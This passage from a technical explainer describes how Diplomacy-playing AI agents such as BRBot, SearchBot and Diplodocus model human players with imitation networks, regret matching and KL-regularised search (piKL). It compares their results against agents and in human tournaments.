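Planning can help with some of these errors, because strong players plan too. Suppose that in some position one order wins a centre whatever the other players do, but only 10% of the players in the records notice it. An imitation model gives the order a probability of 10%, but the correct figure for an expert who always finds it is close to 100%. A program that works out the consequences of each order can calculate that this one is unusually good and raise its probability, even if the training data includes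 few experts in that position.

The same correction can make predictions worse if the program relies too heavily on its own calculations. DORA planned well but failed to follow other agents' conventions, and experts may prefer a conventional order to one that a program rates slightly higher. The program therefore has to combine its calculations with a record of what people do. The planning method piKL does this by penalising plans that stray from an imitation model, and its accuracy in predicting people is one reason to use it.

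### One model for everyone

Diplomat and DipBlue kept a separate estimate for each opponent. DipNet and the blueprint use one model of the whole population of players. Their predictions change only when their inputs from the game change, not because they learn about a particular person.

This can still produce something close to a personal prediction. Consider the loyal and opportunistic Austrians again, and suppose Turkey doesn't know which kind it faces. It initially expects Austria to keep its promise 70% of the time. If Austria then breaks one, Turkey can update its estimate with Bayes' rule. A loyal player breaks 5% of promises and an opportunist 55%, so the probability that Austria is loyal falls from 50% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.55), or 8.3%. The chance that Austria keeps its next promise is now

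0.083 × 0.95 + 0.917 × 0.45 ≈ 0.49

In the earlier example, attacking Rumania was better for Turkey than holding only if this chance was above 0.5, so a single betrayal is just enough to make Turkey hold. If Austria had kept its promise, the estimate would have risen to 0.79.

A neural network can learn the same pattern from the records without doing this calculation explicitly. If players who attacked a neighbour last turn usually attack again, the network can predict another attack even with no other information about the player.

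How well a model predicts players' orders depends on how much of the game it receives as input. DipNet receives only the current board and the orders from the last movement phase. If Austria betrays Turkey in the spring of 1902, DipNet's input that fall includes those orders. By the spring of 1903 it no longer does, and the betrayal can affect DipNet's prediction only through the board or the orders that followed. DipBlue's trust ratio is much cruder, but it can reflect a betrayal for longer.

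Gray and colleagues had player IDs, so they could in principle have trained a model on each player's past games, but they used the IDs to select good players instead. In anonymous online games, an agent with such a model wouldn't know which player's history to look up. During play, their agent's search assumes that all seven players will follow the same blueprint policy after the current turn.

Meta's Cicero also bases its moves on the messages in the current game, as Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*. Messages give an agent much more information than past orders, because people discuss what they intend to do. But this information is still about the current game, and players may promise things they don't plan to do.

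Gu and colleagues tried to adapt Cicero's output to individual people. Their system, Pholus, advises a human player rather than playing itself. It runs Cicero on that player's game and suggests moves and messages, using the messages the player has sent and the moves the player has entered so far. It updates its advice whenever the player sends another message. Opponents lack this advantage because they can't see the player's moves until everyone reveals theirs.

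The researchers tested Pholus in 12 games with 41 players, and randomly varied on each turn whether a player received advice on moves, messages, both or neither. Beginners accepted 32.6% of the move suggestions and experienced players 6.4%. For messages, the rates were 6.3% and 3.4%. On average, 80% of the beginners' moves matched the advice at the start of a turn, but this fell by about ten percentage points by the end.

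None of these figures directly measures how well Pholus predicted what the players would do. A player may reject advice that fits their plan because they don't trust the program, or accept advice that changes their plan. Pholus also recommends moves that it predicts will score well, which may differ from the moves it predicts the player will make.

The messages show more clearly what Pholus got right and wrong. In one case, Pholus suggested that a player ask another "bounce in Galicia again?", meaning that both should move there and block each other. The player it was advising sent almost the same question. In another game, Italy had captured Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it on the next turn. When Russia asked about the attack, Pholus suggested evasive replies. Italy ignored them and asked Turkey to support its unit in Warsaw, which then survived Russia's attack.

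Pholus identified an immediate topic of conversation in the first case but missed the player's plan in the second. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that Pholus can't base advice on broad intentions, such as staying allied with Germany while defeating Austria. When players said they wanted an alliance with a power, it sometimes suggested attacking that power.

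## Does the best reply to predicted moves beat equilibrium search?

An agent can use an imitation model in two ways. It can assume the other players will move as the model predicts, then look for the orders that score highest against those moves. Or it can assume they will look for good moves too, and use the model only to choose which moves to consider and to predict how the game is likely to continue.

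Gray and colleagues built both kinds of agent on the same blueprint model. BRBot plays a best response to the blueprint, while SearchBot searches for an equilibrium. In the earlier example of Turkey and a mostly honest Austria, the best-response approach would attack Rumania and the equilibrium approach would hold.

### How BRBot chooses its orders

On each turn, BRBot goes through four steps:

1. It lists the sets of orders that the blueprint considers most likely for its own country, usually 3.5 to 5 for each unit it controls. With three units and the higher setting, it has 15 options.
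2. It uses the blueprint to predict the other six players' orders.
3. It estimates how well each option would do against these predictions. To do this, it simulates the turn and the next two or three movement phases, with all seven players following the blueprint, and then uses a value network to estimate the final scores.
4. It plays the option with the highest average score.

BRBot searches only over its own orders, so it makes no allowance for opponents who expect to be exploited.

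### Sampled best response

At DeepMind, Anthony and colleagues developed a similar method called *sampled best response*:

1. The agent samples a few predictions of the other six players' orders from a policy it assumes they follow. In training, it uses two.
2. It samples candidate orders for its own country. In training, it uses 16 sets.
3. It combines every candidate with every prediction and uses a value network to score the position after this one turn.
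4. It plays the candidate with the highest average score.

All candidates face the same predictions, so no candidate wins just because it drew easier opponents.

Using so few predictions makes the agent's choice partly random. If Austria keeps its promises 70% of the time, two samples will both show a loyal Austria 49% of the time, both show a betrayal 9% of the time, and disagree 42% of the time. An agent that attacks when both show loyalty, holds when both show betrayal, and tosses a coin when they disagree will attack 70% of the time. An exact best response would attack every time, which makes it easier to predict.

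Anthony and colleagues tried this method on their own imitation network, using 256 candidates and a value network trained on human games. One of the resulting agents scored only 15.8% against six copies of the imitation network, barely more than an equal share. One imitation network scored 28.1% against six of these agents. The researchers suspect that the value network was inaccurate on positions that arise in games between programs.

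BRBot did far better, scoring 69.3% against six copies of the blueprint. This may be partly because it simulates a few more phases before relying on its value network. Predicting opponents' moves accurately is of little use if the agent can't evaluate the resulting positions well. However, the networks and scoring rules also differed.

### Repeating the best response

*Best response policy iteration* repeats the process to train stronger networks:

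1. Start with a policy network and a value network trained on human games.
2. Generate new games in which all seven players choose their orders by sampled best response.
3. Train the policy network to predict the chosen orders and the value network to predict the results.
4. Return to step 2 with the new networks.

Repeatedly playing the best response can trap a player in a cycle. Anthony and colleagues studied this in Colonel Blotto, a game where players divide coins among several fields and try to win the most fields. With ten coins and three fields, 5–4–1 beats 4–3–3, 3–5–2 beats 5–4–1, and 4–3–3 beats 3–5–2, so a player who always replies to the opponent's last split can cycle through these three forever. In Blotto, exact best responses to the latest policy made no progress, but sampled best responses did much better.

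The researchers also tested versions that respond to a mixture of all earlier policies instead of only the latest, which is called *fictitious play*. Both approaches worked in Diplomacy. One copy of each of the three main versions scored between 19.4% and 26.4% against six copies of DipNet, while one DipNet scored at most 2.3% against six copies of any of them. These scores count a win as 1 and split a draw equally among the survivors.

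In its meta-review, the NeurIPS conference asked Anthony and colleagues to make clear that their method starts by effectively computing a best response to the baseline it is compared with. Some of the success against DipNet may therefore come from exploiting that kind of opponent. The source of the candidate orders also affected which opponents the agents could beat. The table shows results for the version that responds only to the latest policy:

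| Source of candidate orders in training | Alone against six DipNets | Alone against six agents from other training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Human imitation network | 24.7% | 9.6% |
| Half from each network | 20.7% | 16.4% |
| Latest trained network | 14.3% | 16.0% |

(The opponents in the last column all learned by best response policy iteration, and include agents from the same run.)

When the agent considered only human-like candidate moves, it did well against programs that imitate people but poorly against stronger ones. It lost its entire advantage over DipNet when it considered only its own candidates. Training against copies of itself made it better at beating similar agents, and including human-like candidates kept it effective against human-like opponents.

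### How SearchBot looks for an equilibrium

SearchBot considers all seven players' options:

1. For each player, it lists the sets of orders that the blueprint considers most likely, as BRBot does for itself.
2. It runs regret matching, which DORA also used, on all these options.
3. To score an option, it simulates the next two or three movement phases with the blueprint and then uses the value network, again like BRBot.
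4. It plays its own part of the solution, drawing its orders from the policy in the final iteration.

Regret matching keeps a running total, the *regret*, for each option *a*. At each iteration *t*, it draws one option for every player and updates every regret:

*R*ₜ₊₁(*a*) = *R*ₜ(*a*) + *v*(*a*) − Σ πₜ(*b*) *v*(*b*)

Here *v*(*a*) is the player's estimated score from option *a* if the other players use the options just drawn. The sum runs over all the player's options *b*, weighted by their current probabilities πₜ(*b*), so it is the average score of the player's current policy. An option's regret rises if it would have beaten that average and falls if it would have done worse. The next policy gives each option a probability in proportion to its regret, ignoring negative values:

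πₜ₊₁(*a*) = max(0, *R*ₜ₊₁(*a*)) / Σ max(0, *R*ₜ₊₁(*b*))

If no option has a positive regret, all become equally likely.

In the one-turn game between Turkey and Austria, both start by choosing at random. Suppose the first draw has Turkey attacking Rumania and Austria keeping its promise. Against this Austria, Turkey gains 1 centre by attacking and 0 by holding, so its current policy averages 0.5. The regret for attacking rises to 0.5, and the regret for holding falls to −0.5. Only attacking has a positive regret, so Turkey will attack for certain in the next iteration. Austria would have gained a centre by betraying Turkey, so it switches to betrayal.

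| After iteration | Turkey's regrets (attack, hold) | Chance that Turkey attacks next | Austria's regrets (keep, betray) | Chance that Austria betrays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0 | 50% | 0, 0 | 50% |
| 1 | +0.5, −0.5 | 100% | −0.5, +0.5 | 100% |
| 2 | +0.5, +0.5 | 50% | −1.5, +0.5 | 100% |
| 3 | 0, +1 | 0% | −2.5, +0.5 | 100% |

(The last row assumes that the third draw has Turkey attacking.)

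In the second iteration, Turkey attacks and Austria betrays it. Holding would have saved Turkey a centre, so its regret for not holding rises. After the third iteration, Turkey settles on holding, as it does in every equilibrium of this game. The calculation never uses the 70% chance that a human Austria will keep its promise.

Drawing one option per player keeps the calculation manageable. With five options per unit, the opening turn has about 228 million combinations of the players' options, but each iteration scores only 110 individual options. In games with 24-hour turns, SearchBot typically ran 2,048 iterations, which took about 20 minutes. In live games, it ran 256 in about two minutes.

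With seven players, regret matching guarantees only a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single option while the others kept to the pattern. But Gray and colleagues found that the average policies came close to an ordinary equilibrium of the simplified one-turn game. Separate runs of the search also produced compatible policies, so the players in these tests didn't follow conflicting equilibria.

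The researchers printed one run of the search for the game's opening turn. Three of the eight Turkish options show how far it moved from the blueprint:

| Turkish opening | Probability in the blueprint | Probability after the search | Estimated final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet to the Black Sea, armies to Bulgaria and Armenia | 25.3% | 82.6% | 13.8% |
| Fleet to the Black Sea, armies to Bulgaria and Constantinople | 61.7% | 3.1% | 12.8% |
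| All units hold | 4.5% | 0.001% | 3.3% |

The move to Armenia is more aggressive because Armenia borders a Russian home centre. Its estimated score is only one point higher than the usual opening's, but that was enough for the search to make it by far the most likely choice. Small errors in the estimates can therefore greatly change SearchBot's play.

The blueprint also gives a surprisingly high probability to Turkey doing nothing. Anthony and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own imitation network, which sometimes held all its units for many turns in a row. They attribute this to players who abandon online games, whose units are recorded as holding until the end. A best response to the blueprint is calculated as if Turkey will do nothing as often as the blueprint predicts, whereas SearchBot gives this almost no probability.

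Equilibrium search helps against careful opponents, but it can also choose moves that people wouldn't. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) tested search methods on 226 human games. A search that stayed closer to an imitation model predicted people's moves about six percentage points more accurately than ordinary equilibrium search. It also scored about five points more against six copies of the imitation model.

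### Why SearchBot is only partly an equilibrium player

SearchBot solves a much smaller game than Diplomacy. Each player chooses once from a few human-like options and then receives an estimated score. Human data shapes both the options and the scores, whereas DORA learned both from self-play.

SearchBot's simulations also assume that everyone will follow the blueprint after the current turn. If people usually fail to punish a betrayal, the blueprint learns this habit, and the simulations make betrayal look more profitable than it would be against opponents who retaliated. SearchBot can therefore exploit predictable mistakes on later turns, even though it assumes that its opponents will choose well on the current turn.

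SearchBot can also miss good moves because it considers only those that humans are likely to play. When one player is about to win, the others usually have to cooperate to stop that player, but SearchBot sometimes keeps attacking the players it needs as allies. Gray and colleagues confirmed that in some of these positions, none of the moves SearchBot considered could prevent the loss. Players have many more units late in the game, so the most likely moves make up a smaller share of the possible ones.

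### The two agents head to head

Gray and colleagues ran 1v6 tests with both agents, the blueprint and two versions of DipNet. One version, DipNet RL, had received further training by reinforcement learning. Each row of the table gives the lone agent's score against six copies of the agent at the top:

| Lone agent | Six DipNets | Six DipNet RLs | Six blueprints | Six BRBots | Six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
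| DipNet | – | 6.7% | 11.6% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| DipNet RL | 18.9% | – | 10.5% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Blueprint | 20.2% | 7.5% | – | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| BRBot | 67.3% | 43.7% | 69.3% | – | 11.1% |
| SearchBot | 51.1% | 35.2% | 52.7% | 17.2% | – |

BRBot scores higher than SearchBot against all three weaker agents, and the gap is largest against the blueprint, at 16.6 percentage points. Both agents choose from the same kind of options and estimate scores in the same way, so this gap is a fairly good measure of what BRBot gains by relying on the model's predictions for the current turn. It doesn't measure the full gain from exploitation, because SearchBot also benefits from the blueprint's mistakes on later turns.

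SearchBot does better when the two agents play each other. It scores 17.2% alone against six BRBots, slightly above an equal share, while BRBot scores 11.1% alone against six SearchBots. BRBot prepares for opponents who follow the blueprint, and SearchBot doesn't follow it.

The blueprint was an ideal opponent for BRBot, which had a model of all six players' policy and faced players that didn't adapt to being exploited. The 67.3% against DipNet suggests that the model doesn't have to be exact, but DipNet learned from many of the same human games and probably plays much like the blueprint. The table therefore gives good evidence that a best response can exploit a population of imitation networks, but little evidence of how much it would gain against six unfamiliar players.

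### SearchBot against people

SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy and had an average score of 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. It won 16 games, drew 43 and lost 57. The site's rating system, which accounts for the strength of opponents, ranked it 17th of 901 no-press players. In most of the games, survivors split draws equally. Under sum-of-squares scoring, which was used in SearchBot's training, its average would have been 30.9%.

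These games show that SearchBot could compete with good human players, but its 26.6% score combines results from different versions of the program. Over the three months of play, the researchers fixed serious bugs, improved the algorithm and updated the model. Results for individual countries are also uncertain, because SearchBot played each one only 14 to 19 times. It averaged 38.0% as England, three times the human average, but 14.6% as Turkey, below the human average of 18.2%.

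It is also hard to tell how much of SearchBot's success came from exploiting people and how much from better tactics. Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion, reviewed seven of its games and gave them marks ranging from 2 to 10 out of 10. In one, he thought it was choosing the moves "most likely to result in an error by the opponent", as one would expect from an agent that exploits human habits. But he called its early attack on Austria as Italy wrong against human players, and he criticised it in another game for continuing to attack Germany while a rival went on to win.

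Gray and colleagues reported no games between BRBot and people, so their results don't show whether it would have done better than SearchBot against people. In their later paper on Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues tested a retrained BRBot. It averaged 23% in a human tournament, but SearchBot didn't take part. In matches among a varied group of agents, the retrained BRBot scored 18%, the original SearchBot 7%, and HedgeBot, a similar equilibrium-search agent with a newer network, 14%. The retrained BRBot had learned its best response over whole games, while HedgeBot searched only one turn ahead, so BRBot's lead may come as much from the extra training as from the best response.

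## How can an agent exploit its model of people without trusting it too far?

BRBot treats its imitation model as an exact description of the other players. SearchBot uses the model to list likely moves, but then ignores the model's predictions for the current turn. A planning method called piKL lies between the two. It looks for good moves for every player, but lowers a player's utility when that player's policy differs from the imitation model. The weight of this penalty determines how much the agent relies on the record of human play.

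The method comes from *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Bakhtin and colleagues extended it and used it to train Diplodocus, which they tested in a tournament against people.

### A penalty for unusual play

In piKL, the imitation model serves as the *anchor policy*, written τ. Each player looks for the policy π with the highest utility:

utility = *u*(π) − λ · KL(π, τ)

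Here *u*(π) is the player's expected score against the other players' policies, and λ (lambda) is the weight of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(π, τ) = Σ π(*a*) log(π(*a*) / τ(*a*))

The sum is over all options *a*, and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and grows when π often picks options that are rare under the anchor policy.

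In the earlier game with two towns, people guard A 70% of the time. A defender who tosses a coin instead has a divergence of 0.087 from this habit, and one who always guards B has a divergence of 1.20. At λ = 0.1, their penalties are about 0.009 and 0.12 respectively, both fairly small compared with the 1 point the attacker scores for striking an unguarded town.

The best policy has a simple form. At the maximum, a player can't gain by shifting a little probability from one option to another. If *Q*(*a*) is the expected score of option *a*, this means that *Q*(*a*) − λ log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)) has the same value for every option. Rearranging gives

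π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

where ∝ means "in proportion to". The player starts from the human probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the option's score. A very large λ makes all these factors almost equal, so the player keeps to the human habit. As λ approaches zero, even a tiny advantage in score outweighs the habit.

λ is in the same units as the score, which makes it easier to interpret. If people choose one option ten times less often than another, piKL makes the two equally likely when the rarer one scores higher by λ · log 10, or 2.3λ. In Diplomacy, this is 23 percentage points of the final score at λ = 0.1 but only 0.23 points at λ = 0.001.

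In SearchBot's analysis of the opening turn, the blueprint gave Turkey's usual opening a probability of 61.7% and the more aggressive move to Armenia 25.3%, although the estimated score for Armenia was one percentage point higher. If Turkey had only these two openings and the estimates stayed fixed, the blueprint would choose Armenia 29% of the time. piKL would choose it 31% of the time at λ = 0.1, 53% at λ = 0.01 and more than 99.9% at λ = 0.001.

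### Planning for every player at once

The scores *Q*(*a*) depend on what the other players do, and they are also adjusting their policies. piKL therefore has to find all the policies together. Like SearchBot, it takes a list of likely orders for each player, repeatedly draws one option per player and updates every policy, but it uses a different update. It keeps a running average *Q*(*a*) of each option's scores against the moves drawn so far, and recalculates the policies with the rule

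πₜ(*a*) ∝ exp( (*Q*ₜ₋₁(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*)) / (κₜ₋₁ + λ) )

where *t* counts the iterations and κ is a positive number that shrinks towards zero. Early on, κ keeps the policies from reacting too strongly to a few random draws. Once κ is negligible, the rule becomes the formula above, τ(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ). With λ = 0, the anchor policy drops out and the rule becomes *hedge*, a standard method for finding equilibria that works much like regret matching.

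In the two-town game, suppose that the defender's anchor policy guards A 70% of the time and the attacker's strikes each town half the time. If both players use the same λ, piKL settles on these policies:

| λ | Chance that the defender guards A | Chance that the attacker strikes B |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 70% | 50% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 58.2% |
| 0.5 | 60.6% | 60.4% |
| 0.1 | 50.8% | 54.1% |
| Close to 0 | 50% | 50% |

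At λ = 1, the attacker strikes B 58.2% of the time, so a defender concedes 0.582 on average by guarding A and 0.418 by guarding B. Guarding B is better by 0.164. Under the anchor policy, the odds of guarding A are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Multiplying them by exp(−0.164) gives odds of 1.98, or a 66.5% probability of guarding A. At λ = 0.1, the penalty for departing from the anchor policy is so weak that the defender's habit of guarding A almost disappears.

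The attacker favours B most at a λ of around 0.5. A larger λ keeps it closer to its own habit of tossing a coin, while a smaller λ leads it to expect that the defender has corrected the bias towards A, leaving little to exploit. Against people who actually guard A 70% of the time, the attacker earns at most about 0.54 at any λ, far less than the 0.7 it would get by always striking B. piKL with a single λ therefore exploits people cautiously, because the same λ sets how closely the attacker keeps to its own habits and how closely it expects the defender to keep to theirs.

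### What the theory guarantees

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* proves two theorems about piKL. One shows that, in the long run, the divergence of a player's average policy from the anchor policy is at most *D*/λ, where *D* is the range of possible scores. This limit holds for any number of players and whatever the opponents do, but it is often too loose to matter. In the two-town game, the defender's divergence from its anchor policy can't exceed 1.2 anyway, so the theorem only restricts it when λ is above about 0.83.

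The other theorem bounds exploitability in two-player zero-sum games. piKL's average policies come close to an ordinary equilibrium, and neither player can gain more than λ · β by deviating, where β is the logarithm of 1 divided by the smallest probability in that player's anchor policy. For the defender with a 70/30 habit, β is log(1/0.3), or about 1.2, so at λ = 0.1 the defender could gain at most 0.12. It would actually gain about 0.04 by always guarding B.

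This second result doesn't hold in seven-player Diplomacy, for the same reasons that ordinary equilibrium policies lose their guarantee there. The agent's performance against people has to be measured in experiments.

piKL is also related to the *quantal response equilibrium*, a model of imperfect players that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey published in 1995. In that model, people make mistakes, but the probability of a choice falls exponentially with how much worse it is than the best one. piKL gives the same result when the anchor policy treats all options as equally likely. The human anchor adds information about which mistakes people tend to make. In the two-town game, the towns are equally valuable, so a quantal response equilibrium would predict that people guard A half the time, however error-prone they are. Only records of their play can reveal that they prefer A.

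### How well piKL predicts and plays

The piKL paper compares different values of λ in no-press Diplomacy. In the table below, the middle column gives the score of one piKL agent against six copies of the imitation model. The right-hand column gives its average score in games where all seven players were drawn at random from a pool of eight agents, including earlier imitation and search agents. Each λ had its own pool.

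| λ | Alone against six imitation models | In a mixed pool of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% | 15.6% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% | 29.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% | 32.9% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% | 31.8% |
| 0 (ordinary hedge) | 46.5% | 31.7% |

At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted people's moves about as accurately as the imitation model, but it scored well above an equal share when playing against six copies of that model. At λ = 0.001, it predicted people's moves less accurately than the imitation model, though still more accurately than ordinary equilibrium search.

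It also beat ordinary hedge by 6.2 percentage points against the imitation models, or about 2.6 standard errors. Staying slightly close to human play therefore seems to help an agent win against human-like opponents, perhaps because it predicts their moves better. In the mixed pool, the advantage over hedge was only 1.2 points, which could easily be chance.

Newer networks improved the score over earlier agents far more than the penalty did. In the pool that included the λ = 0.001 agent, SearchBot averaged 13.4%, while RMBot, a similar agent with newer networks, averaged 31.3%.

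Agents trained by self-play predicted people much worse. DORA's most likely order matched the human one only 29.1% of the time. The human-initialised agent's matched 37.8% of the time, even though it kept taking its candidate moves from the imitation model during training. Starting from human play, or choosing among human-like moves, isn't enough to keep an agent's predictions human-like.

Planning could improve predictions because strong players plan too, as discussed earlier. The best evidence for this comes from chess, where the same researchers combined a tree search with networks called Maia, which imitate online players of a given rating. The search helped more with stronger players, raising accuracy from 53.2% to 54.3% for those rated around 1900 but only from 51.1% to 51.3% for those rated around 1100. For the stronger group, it also helped more when players had longer to plan. The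 gain was 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in 15-minute games with extra time for each move.

In Diplomacy, however, piKL was only about as accurate as the imitation model. Judging a Diplomacy order takes calculation, as in chess, but it also requires predicting what six other people will do at the same time. An agent's estimates of the best orders may therefore predict people's choices less well than they do in chess.

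### Other people have many values of λ

Using a single λ assumes that all players are equally good at finding strong moves. Bakhtin and colleagues replaced it with a probability distribution over several values in a method called distributional lambda piKL, or DiL-piKL. On each iteration, every player draws a λ from the distribution and uses it to pick a policy. The higher the λ, the more the player follows human habits rather than looking for the highest score. Bakhtin and colleagues describe players with different λ values as different *types*, and the distribution reflects uncertainty about each player's type.

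During a game, Diplodocus gives equal weight to λ values of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Suppose that an imitation model gives a blunder a probability of 10%, and that the player's only other option is a sound move. The table shows how likely each type would be to make the blunder if it cost 2 or 20 percentage points of the final score:

| Model of the player | Blunder costing 2 points | Blunder costing 20 points |
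|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 10% | 10% |
| λ = 0.1 | 8.3% | 1.5% |
| λ = 0.01 | 1.5% | Almost 0% |
| λ = 0.001 or 0.0001 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Equal mix of the four types | 2.5% | 0.4% |

An agent that best-responds to the imitation model would expect the serious blunder as often as the minor one. Mixing λ values makes the serious blunder much less likely in the agent's model without ruling it out. A single λ of 0.01 would make it practically impossible, leaving the agent unprepared when somebody did blunder badly.

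Lowering the predicted probability of blunders isn't always right. If people do make the blunder 10% of the time, as the imitation model predicts, an agent using the mix misses a chance to exploit it. The adjustment is most useful where the imitation model is unreliable, such as in rare positions.

### Modelling one λ and playing another

An agent built to exploit people shouldn't share all the habits it expects of them. DiL-piKL therefore separates the λ values used to model the players from the one the agent plays with. While calculating policies, it draws the agent's λ from the same distribution as everyone else's, so the other players respond to an agent of unknown type. The agent then chooses its orders using a low λ that is hidden from the modelled players.

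After the first turn, Diplodocus plays with λ = 0.0001, the lowest value in its distribution. On the first turn, it models players with values from 0.01 to about 0.3 and plays with 0.01 itself, so that its openings are more varied and more like people's.

With different choices of the two values, the same method can imitate people, play a best response to imitation, or play an equilibrium. The table shows this for the attacker in the two-town game, with a single modelled λ for simplicity:

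| Modelled λ | Played λ | Chance of striking B | Score if people guard A 70% of the time | Score if they always guard B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | Very large | 50% (imitation) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Very large | Close to 0 | 100% (best response to imitation) | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Close to 0 | Close to 0 | 50% (equilibrium) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 58% | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 96% | 0.69 | 0.04 |
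| 0.1 | 0.01 | 84% | 0.63 | 0.16 |

(Imitation and equilibrium look the same here only because the attacker's human habit happens to be a coin toss.)

When the attacker models the defender with λ = 1 but plays λ = 0.1, it earns almost as much from people's habit as a full best response would, and it is almost as easy to punish. Even when it models the defender with λ = 0.1, and so expects the defender to guard A only 50.8% of the time, an attacker playing λ = 0.01 still strikes B 84% of the time. With such a low λ, an expected bias of less than one percentage point makes the attacker quite predictable.

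DiL-piKL is cautious in how it forecasts opponents' play. It assumes that they will avoid many of the mistakes an imitation model predicts, then exploits the remaining mistakes almost without restraint. This can keep the agent from relying on a blunder that opponents don't make, but it doesn't limit the agent's losses if the forecast is wrong.

The restricted Nash response, a poker method that mixes a model of the opponent with a free opponent, controls this risk. DiL-piKL comes close to this method when it mixes two types, one that follows the anchor policy exactly and one that has no penalty for departing from it. But the free opponent in the poker method responds to the policy the player actually uses, while the free type in DiL-piKL responds to an agent that might have any λ in the distribution, so it prepares for a more human-like opponent than the one it faces.

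### Training Diplodocus

Bakhtin and colleagues trained Diplodocus by self-play, following almost the same procedure as for DORA, with three main changes:

- The networks started from human play instead of from nothing. The imitation model learned from much the same webDiplomacy games as the blueprint.
- DiL-piKL replaced regret matching as the way to choose moves on each turn. The anchor policy stayed fixed throughout, so self-play couldn't gradually change what counted as human.
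- The agent no longer searched for variations on its best orders. The researchers found this unnecessary because the human anchor policy already made play varied enough.

Diplodocus-Low trained with types of λ = 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with types of 0.01 and 0.1. In training games, the program chose each move using a randomly drawn type, so the networks learned from both human-like moves and the positions that follow from more calculated ones.

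This training also gives a better estimate of who is winning. In some positions, a few players can hold a line of provinces indefinitely if they give exactly the right orders every turn. An imitation model that occasionally blunders will eventually lose the line in simulation, so an agent that relies on it will underestimate the defenders. Diplodocus learned from games in which the players kept human habits but blundered less, so it could value such positions correctly.

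Training the networks with DiL-piKL seems to matter more than using it to plan during play. When Bakhtin and colleagues applied DiL-piKL to networks that had only imitated people, it did little or no better than ordinary hedge in games against a mix of agents. It did much better with networks that had trained with DiL-piKL. During training, Diplodocus-High grew much stronger while remaining good at predicting the moves in about 630 human games that the imitation model hadn't seen. DORA and a version that started from human networks without a penalty did far worse in both strength and prediction.

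For comparison, the researchers trained a new BRBot by nearly the same procedure. In each training game, one player used λ = 0 and tried only to maximise its score, while the other six followed the imitation model. This BRBot learned its best response over whole games, so comparing Diplodocus with it is a demanding test of whether Diplodocus gains by trusting the imitation model less.

### Two hundred games against people

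Bakhtin and colleagues tested Diplodocus-High, Diplodocus-Low, BRBot and DORA in a no-press tournament in 2022. Each agent played 50 games, each time against six people. The 62 human participants ranged from beginners to experts and came from webDiplomacy and Diplomacy mailing lists. They knew every game included one agent but not which player it was, so they couldn't simply gang up on it.

The researchers paid players by the hour instead of by results, to discourage collusion. Players had five minutes per turn. Games ended at random, with a 20% chance each game year from 1909 to 1912 and a 40% chance each year from 1913. Players knew these odds, and the agents had trained with them.

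The table shows the six highest-ranked participants and DORA. The ranking covers the 43 participants, human and AI, who played at least five games. It uses Elo ratings, which account for the strength of the opponents and the countries a player received. The table gives average sum-of-squares scores with standard errors.

| Rank | Participant | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
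| 2 | Human | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| 4 | Human | 22% ± 9% | 7 |
| 5 | Human | 22% ± 3% | 57 |
| 6 | BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| 32 | DORA | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

Both versions of Diplodocus scored nearly twice an equal share. Only two people had higher averages than Diplodocus-High, and they had played just one and two games respectively. The researchers acknowledge that the margins of error are too large to prove Diplodocus better than the best humans, but the results do show that it played at about the level of the experts in this group.

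In games with real people, Diplodocus-High outscored DORA by 14 percentage points, or 2.8 standard errors. This confirms what matches between agents had suggested, that training without human data was a serious handicap. One expert who reviewed DORA's games noticed that, when playing Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack, and that it did not account for players who wanted revenge.

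BRBot scored 23% against unfamiliar people, about 2.2 standard errors above an equal share. Its opponents in the earlier test had been six copies of an imitation model. The new result is encouraging for simple exploitation because it suggests that an imperfect model of the average player was good enough to beat a varied group of real players.

The tournament had one significant flaw. Contrary to instructions, the contractor running the games ended roughly the first 80 too early, so too many finished between 1909 and 1911. This favoured players who took an early lead over those who had planned for a longer game. In up to 40% of the tournament, the agents also faced different conditions from those they had trained for. The researchers corrected the problem as soon as they found it.

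Some of the 62 human players also played much more often than others. One played in 57 of the 200 games and another in 51, so the agents' scores depend partly on how they did against a few regulars.

### Was it better to trust the model less?

The comparison between Diplodocus and BRBot bears most directly on how far an agent should trust its model. Diplodocus-High scored 4 percentage points more. Each score has a standard error of 4 points, so the standard error of the difference is

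√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

and the gap is only about 0.7 standard errors. If the two agents were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear almost half the time. To make a real difference of 4 points stand out at two standard errors, each agent would have needed about 400 games instead of 50.

Bakhtin and colleagues also asked three Diplomacy experts to judge the agents without knowing which was which. Each expert received seven games played by each agent, one as each country, and no two experts saw the same games. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, the most human-like and the one they would most like to work with.

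The experts agreed on much less than this suggests. One called Diplodocus-Low's play "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". The expert who admired it ranked BRBot second, slightly ahead of Diplodocus-High. With only seven games per agent, an expert's opinion could depend heavily on which games they received.

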